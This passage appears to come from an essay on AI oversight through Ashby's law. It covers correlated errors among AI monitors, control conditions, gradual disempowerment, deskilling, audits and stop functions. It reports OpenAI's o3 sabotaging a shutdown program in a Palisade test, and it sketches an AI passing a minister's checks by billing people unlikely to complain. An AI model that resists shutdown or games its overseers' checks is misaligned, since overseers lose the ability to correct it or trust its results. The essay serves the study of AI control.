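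They also found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right on 71 per cent of questions and a large Llama model right on 67 per cent, but on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The tests measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old, so the results might not carry over to agents that work for hours.

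Later studies of newer models point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two answers was better. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into a number of independent judges:

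n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only as much evidence as about 1.8 independent judges (1/0.56). This figure doesn't predict how often their majority vote is right. If monitors each missed 5 per cent of failures and their errors were correlated at 0.56, adding a second monitor would reduce the share missed to 2.9 per cent.

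Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the meaning of one related to the other. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority answer was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model did as well as the whole panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people gave. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few errors may be reasonable readings.

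People also make similar mistakes. The comparable figure for human judges in Kohli's data was between 4.0 and 5.8. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Some results are more favourable to panels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product descriptions. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new set of instructions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models had a correlation of only 0.12. But this estimate is based on 62 tasks, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost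 0.4.

Nobody has established why the errors are so similar. A likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. If so, the similar errors and the amplification have the same source. A model has far more variety than its developers could have specified because it takes so much from its surroundings, and models that learn from the same surroundings will tend to have the same gaps.

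This suggests choosing a second monitor that differs from the first, even if it is weaker. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of much smaller, less accurate ones. If the first monitor misses 5 per cent of failures, a weak second one misses 40 per cent, and their errors have that correlation, together they miss 2.7 per cent. That is slightly less than two strong monitors whose errors correlate at 0.56.

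The weak monitor helps only if its alarm is acted on even when the strong one raises none. In a majority vote, several weak judges may outvote the strong ones. On one of the two datasets that Hossain and colleagues used, adding five small models to six leading ones gave 91.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 per cent. A weak monitor will also raise more false alarms, which somebody must deal with.

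The second check need not be a language model. A short program that compares monthly totals could find the supermarket's 5p fault, which two AI monitors reading single orders would both miss. The manager who knew about the funeral is another good check, because her information came from outside the system.

### What regulates the last regulator?

If an AI system needs a regulator, and that regulator is another AI system, the second would seem to need one too, and so on without end. Ashby considered a version of this objection. If every regulator has to be made by another, where did the first come from? He replied that natural selection has long favoured organisms that regulate well. Good regulators could therefore appear without a designer, and some of them now make others.

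This explains how there can be regulators at all, but it gives an overseer little reassurance about any particular one. Natural selection tests regulators by letting the bad ones die, so the survivors are good at surviving but not necessarily at what anyone else wants from them. A company can use the same method for mistakes it can survive, by replacing monitors that let too many through, but not for a disaster that would destroy the company the first time it happened.

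Ashby's example of the mechanics suggests a more practical answer. He adds a doctor who keeps the twenty mechanics healthy and might claim to regulate the rooms at a third level. On the figures above, the air conditioners make 24,000 corrections an hour and the mechanics make 20 repairs a day. The doctor might see one sick mechanic a fortnight. The work shrinks at each level, so it soon becomes small enough for one person to handle.

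It also matters that a failure at any level shows up in the rooms. If the doctor is incompetent, the mechanics stay ill, the machines stay broken and the people in the building get hot. They can complain without knowing anything about medicine or air conditioning. A chain of regulators can end with people when it is easier for them to recognise a bad outcome than to prevent it.

For many tasks, people can judge an AI system's results without knowing how it produced them. Customers notice an empty shelf without knowing how a store chain forecasts demand. An AI system may need days to find a mathematical proof, but if it writes the proof in a formal language, a small and well-understood program can check every step. A mathematician then only has to check that the theorem is the one she wanted.

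Building such a regulator is harder when people can't see the bad outcomes. Suppose one AI monitor passes 4,000 of the supermarket's 400,000 nightly orders to a second monitor, which passes 40 to a person. Even if she judges those 40 carefully, she learns nothing about the bad orders that the monitors let through. Like the auditors who sampled 10,000 decisions, she could check a few hundred of the other orders at random, but she could find nothing wrong and still miss thousands of bad ones.

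She would learn more by planting 200 orders she knows are bad, as the bank manager did with loans. If 190 of them reach her, the monitors miss about 5 per cent of faults of that kind. But she can plant only the kinds of fault she has thought of. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in simulators.

For some tasks, nobody can reliably recognise a bad result, even when they examine it directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI systems safe includes many such tasks. Even without trying to deceive anyone, AI agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor the human researchers notice. The developers would then be wrongly confident that their next model was safe.

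Suppose an AI system writes an assessment of whether a new model is safe to release, a second reviews the assessment and a third reviews the review. The developers can read all three documents, but they may have no sign of failure as obvious as the hot room that results from a broken thermostat. If all three systems miss the same problem, each review will make the developers more confident without making the assessment more accurate. The problem may then go unnoticed until people use the model after its release.

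## What control do people keep when AI systems do the regulating?

Some writers cite Ashby's law to argue that nobody can control AI systems much more capable than people, whatever monitors or limits surround them. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that complete control of such systems is impossible, using impossibility results from thirteen fields, including voting theory and physics. Much of his section on control theory is about Ashby's work.

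### The impossibility argument

A short version of the argument often appears in online discussions of AI:

1. A controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls.
2. An AI system more capable than people has more variety than they do.
3. Therefore people can't control it.

The argument fails at its first step, because Ashby's law compares a regulator's responses with the disturbances that threaten an essential variable, not the total complexity of the two sides. A cell door with two positions, open and shut, can hold a prisoner whose brain has about 100 trillion connections, because almost nothing he can think or say affects whether he gets out. The warden has to worry only about the few things that do, such as picking the lock or bribing a guard.

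Yampolskiy reasons differently. He compares the AI system with the world it faces, and his argument has roughly these steps:

1. The real world presents nearly infinite possibilities, and a superintelligence needs enough variety to act safely in all of them.
2. Only a system that can create new knowledge of any kind has that much variety.
3. Nobody can limit what such a system produces without removing variety it needs for safety.
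4. Therefore nobody can control it.

An unlimited set of situations may need only a few responses. For example, people can respond to many different office fires by leaving through the nearest exit. Even if a system needs an unlimited variety of responses, people may still be able to rule some out, just as removing all the odd numbers leaves infinitely many even ones. A system that runs a power station must cope with faults nobody foresaw, but it's hard to imagine a fault it could fix only by sending the staff's medical records to a newspaper. Finding limits that remove the dangerous actions and keep the useful ones may be very difficult in practice, but Ashby's theorem doesn't show that it's impossible.

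Yampolskiy also argues that people can't model a superintelligence, and Conant and Ashby showed that a regulator must be a model of its system. But in their proof, a model is only a rule that assigns a response to each event. An operator who switches to the backup whenever the lights go out follows such a rule, even if she doesn't know how the main system works.

He has a separate proof that doesn't depend on Ashby. If someone orders an AI system to disobey, it disobeys the order whether it obeys or not, so no system can follow every possible order. This is true, but it is also true of any person who takes orders. In Ashby's game, the order is for an outcome that isn't in the table. A technician still controls a water bath even though she can't make it 25 °C and 37 °C at once.

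Yampolskiy mainly argues that people can't have safety and control "with 100% certainty", but nobody has that with any powerful technology. Two weaker claims still hold. People can't do the regulating themselves once there are more important choices than they can judge. A capable system may also look for ways around its limits, so a count of the known ways can be too low.

He also quotes Ashby's remark that a regulator that learns only from errors gets less information as it improves, because there are fewer errors to learn from. People who judge an AI system by its failures also get less information as it improves, so they may know least about it when they have most reason to rely on it. If 10 per cent of its decisions fail, finding out whether a decision failed gives them 0.47 bits of information on average. At 1 per cent they get 0.08 bits, and at 0.1 per cent about 0.01.

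### Control with few bits

People can hand over regulation and still keep control. Ashby shows this by adding a third player, C, to his game. C names the target and R must obey. In the first table, which has three rows and three columns, R can force whichever letter C names. C can therefore order a sequence such as *a, b, a, c, c, a* and get it without seeing D's moves.

Naming one of three letters takes 1.6 bits. If C names a letter once and keeps it for 1,000 rounds while D picks its rows at random, C supplies 1.6 bits and R deals with about 1,585 bits of disturbance. Similarly, a taxi passenger can choose among a million addresses with 20 bits, and the driver deals with the traffic.

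But Ashby simply assumes that R obeys, that R is perfect and that the outcome C wants is in the table. Because R never fails, C has no need to check the outcome or to find another R. Outside the game, people keep control through an AI regulator only if four conditions hold:

1. They can state the target.
2. The system pursues it.
3. They can tell when it doesn't.
4. They can then correct or replace the system.

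The taxi passenger usually meets all of these conditions. She knows the address, the driver wants his fare, she will notice he is going the wrong way if the river is on the wrong side, and she can get out at the next red light.

### A benefits office that invents debts

Suppose an AI system runs a benefits office that pays 200,000 people every fortnight. The full payment is £400, and it falls by 50p for every £1 the claimant earns in that fortnight. The minister tells the system to recover as much overpaid money as possible. The tax office provides only each person's annual earnings, so the system divides them by 26 to estimate their earnings for each fortnight.

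A student has no work for the first half of the year and correctly claims 13 fortnightly payments of £400. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns £1,000 a fortnight for the other half, or £13,000. The system averages this over the whole year, which gives £500 for every fortnight, including those when she was claiming. An income of £500 would have reduced each payment by £250, so the system sends her a bill for 13 × £250 = £3,250, none of which she owes.

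Australia made this mistake between 2015 and 2019 with Robodebt, a program far simpler than modern AI. The government eventually refunded or cancelled about A$1.7 billion of debts affecting more than 400,000 people.

The imaginary minister has set the wrong target. He wants people to receive what the law entitles them to, but he has asked for recovered money, so every false debt that somebody pays counts as a success. A system that guesses what people really want can also go wrong. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the far extreme, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it has inferred that the passenger needs exercise.

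The benefits system pursued the target the minister gave it, so a better instruction might be enough to repair it. A system that pursued something else would be harder to fix. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for each parcel they scan at the right address. A driver can scan a parcel, collect the bonus and keep the parcel. Similarly, if the minister checks only the debts that people dispute, a system rewarded for passing his checks could pass them by billing people who are unlikely to complain.

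The student can tell immediately that something is wrong, but the minister may not hear about it. Suppose the system raises 10,000 debts in a fortnight, 4,000 of them false, and one in ten of the people with false debts appeals. The minister sees 400 appeals and may conclude that 96 per cent of the debts are sound. An official who checked 200 randomly chosen debts against payslips would find about 80 false ones.

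Everyone notices when a power grid fails, but often too late. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio electricity company stopped working and gave no sign of it. For more than an hour, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. The software failure was one cause of that afternoon's blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

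In Australia, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, noticed the problem early enough that much of the harm could have been prevented. From March 2017 he ruled in individual cases that averaging a person's income didn't prove a debt. He could cancel the debt in the case before him but had no power over the others. The department neither appealed against his rulings nor stopped the scheme, and it kept relying on averages until November 2019, 32 months after the first ruling.

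Stopping the whole imaginary office would itself be dangerous, because people need the money for rent and food. If a caseworker can handle 40 claims a day, paying 200,000 people a fortnight by hand takes 500 caseworkers. An office that had kept only 50 could pay one claimant in ten on time. A much simpler fallback would be to pay everyone the same amount as last fortnight. The amount would be wrong for people whose earnings had changed, but the 50 caseworkers could handle their claims first.

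### Setting boundaries and answering for results

Telukunta and colleagues cite practitioners' view that machines should absorb variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. This division of work resembles Ashby's separation of regulator and controller. It does not explain how people would learn that the boundaries they set were wrong.

Telukunta and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could help, borrowed from engineers who run large websites. If a company promises that its site will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the remaining 0.1 per cent is its error budget, and when failures have used up the budget, engineers stop making risky changes. Telukunta and colleagues would apply this to the quality of an AI system's decisions, giving the system more autonomy when more of the budget remains. The benefits office might allow errors in 1 per cent of its cases,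 or 2,000 a fortnight. After 1,000 errors, the system would need a person's approval for any debt above £500, and after 2,000 it could raise no debts.

This corrects the system in stages, so people don't have to choose between tolerating its errors and switching it off. But it depends on an accurate count of errors. If the office counted only successful appeals, it would record 400 errors and leave the system unchanged, even though the true number was 4,000, twice the error budget.

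Making people answer for the results also has a weakness, because the blame can fall on someone who had little control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", since they take the blame for a machine's failure much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A clerk whose name is on 200,000 payments is one example. The minister could change the target, but blaming the clerk would change nothing.

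### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

Chin and colleagues define control as setting realistic goals that wouldn't come about anyway, and then attaining them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Ashby took the goals as given, but this definition makes choosing them part of control. The definition also doesn't require people to control AI directly, as long as they still get what they care about.

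On this view, one always has to ask who has lost control, and of which goal. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, so the crew could have lost control of four and still reached New York. They lost the ship when a fifth flooded. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers might still have reached New York, though late.

The payments company Klarna was in a better position to recover. According to Chin and colleagues, its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. It settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a person. Service on unusual cases then deteriorated badly, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna had lost control of service quality, but it could tell that service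 had declined and could still find people who knew how to do the work.

A formal approval process gives people little control over an AI system's output if they approve it without reading it. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of a 1980 massacre of pro-democracy protesters, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the victims. The company's investigation found that staff had used an AI tool to write the slogan. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process without catching the problem in time, and some of them had signed without opening the attachments.

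Humanity as a whole has no minister to set its targets, but it can still act together, as it did when scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible. Chin and colleagues worry, however, that AI may change what people want. They cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes towards conservative positions. The change persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. A person may therefore state a target clearly and achieve it, even though an algorithm that nobody designed for the purpose influenced their choice of target.

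By this definition, however, people who set only easy goals are in control, because they reliably achieve them. A country that gave up every aim except those its AI systems could readily deliver would count as in control, even though its citizens had much less say over their future than before. Measuring control therefore also requires asking which goals people have stopped setting, and why.

### When institutions no longer need people

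Ashby's result applies to whoever sets the target, including a dictator. Past dictators depended on officials, soldiers and tax collectors, who could delay, bungle or refuse an order. A perfectly obedient AI regulator would do none of these things, and the better it worked, the less a dictator would need anyone's consent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a dictator taking it. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because people influence them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems do most of the work, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. This could result from many separate decisions,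 since each employer may have sensible reasons to replace its staff even if citizens end up with less bargaining power.

In a benefits office with 500 caseworkers, a minister who wants to enforce a cruel rule needs their help. They meet the claimants, and they can object, talk to journalists or go on strike. With an AI system and 50 caseworkers, he hardly needs their help. Voters keep formal control over the target because they can still remove him, but most of the caseworkers who could have resisted from inside are gone.

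Institutions can need people and still treat them badly, as plantation owners did when they used violence to get slaves' labour. Democracies pay pensions to many people who no longer work, so people don't always have to be needed to be treated well. Norway stayed democratic after oil began to supply much of its government's income, though many other oil states are autocracies. People's labour gives them power only if they can withhold it, but votes and courts can protect those who have no labour to withhold.

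Kulveit and colleagues answer that these protections aren't independent, because economic power can buy political and cultural influence. Companies that earned most of a country's income could spend some of it on changing the rules. The mechanism is plausible, but no economy has yet run mostly without human work, so comparisons with oil states are about the best evidence there is. Those comparisons suggest that the strength of a country's democratic institutions before the change matters a great deal.

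### Do people lose the skills they would need?

People can correct or replace a system only if somebody knows how to do its work, or can at least recognise when it goes wrong. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI erodes this ability. People keep their judgement through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become less able to notice what a draft has left out. The argument closely resembles Bainbridge's, but it applies to professionals who still look at every case.

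The article doesn't measure any loss of skill. The best-known measurement comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

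| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients examined** | 795 | 648 |
| **Patients with an adenoma found** | 226 | 145 |
| **Detection rate** | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

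Critics pointed out that the centres did many more examinations after introducing the AI tool (1,382 in three months, including those done with AI), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. It seems unlikely that such experienced doctors forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have begun to look less carefully because they were used to the tool's prompts, and that change would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

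Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. Chin and colleagues report three by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people worked on fractions or reading passages with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. On the fractions test, they solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up on more problems. Suddenly losing the assistant could reduce effort as well as skill, and a fractions test is weak evidence about professionals with years of experience. But AI systems used at work may also fail without warning, so reduced effort matters too.

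How people use AI may affect whether they build skills. Chin and colleagues describe a study of management consultants by Randazzo and colleagues (2025). Consultants who handed both the analysis and the judgement to AI gained no new skills, while those who gave it selected tasks and kept the judgement improved in their own field. The keener consultants may have chosen to do more of the thinking, so the study doesn't prove that changing how people use AI would help everyone.

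The World Economic Forum article proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI system. That is a good test for someone who may have to take over, but too strict for everyone else. The taxi passenger doesn't need to know how to drive, or the student with the false debt how to run a benefits office. A society needs some people who can do the work without AI, and many more who can tell when the result is wrong and get somebody to act.

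### Practice, inspection and the power to stop

People stay able to take over from automated systems by regularly doing the work by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often when conditions allow. Manual skills were also needed in December 2015, when attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours.

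The benefits office could do something similar with a modest amount of staff time. If each of its 50 caseworkers spent one day a fortnight deciding 40 claims without seeing the system's answers, they would cover 2,000 claims, or 1 per cent. Comparing their decisions with the system's would reveal errors that nobody had appealed against. The caseworkers would stay in practice, and the minister would get an estimate of the error rate that didn't come from the system.

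Independent evaluators who work inside AI companies could help establish whether a system pursues its target, because they can examine training records and unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The value of these commitments will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether they are allowed to publish findings the company dislikes.

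Nuclear power provides a longer record. The American nuclear regulator has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin lining. The resident inspectors had access to the site but missed the damage because they hadn't looked in the right place.

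Outside auditors depend less on the company but usually see less. They are mainly useful for telling people when a system is failing. METR and Redwood Research already did some of this when they found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. A law can require audits and still produce very few. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers can largely decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell which of the others were breaking it.

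Authority to shut a system down serves the last condition, correction. AI companies have used this authority on themselves by pausing training, and European law will require a stop function in high-risk systems once the delayed duties apply. But a stop function works only if the AI system doesn't interfere with it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it worked on mathematics problems. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown program and carried on. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but the result shows why the AI system shouldn't be able to reach the switch.

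The authority to stop the system should also belong to someone who loses nothing by using it. A minister who has promised savings will be slow to stop the system that produces them, and a tribunal that can cancel only one debt at a time can't stop it at all. An ombudsman could instead have the power to suspend all new debts while ordinary payments continued. Using that power would take a single yes-or-no decision, or one bit, and if she was wrong, the office would recover some money a few weeks late.
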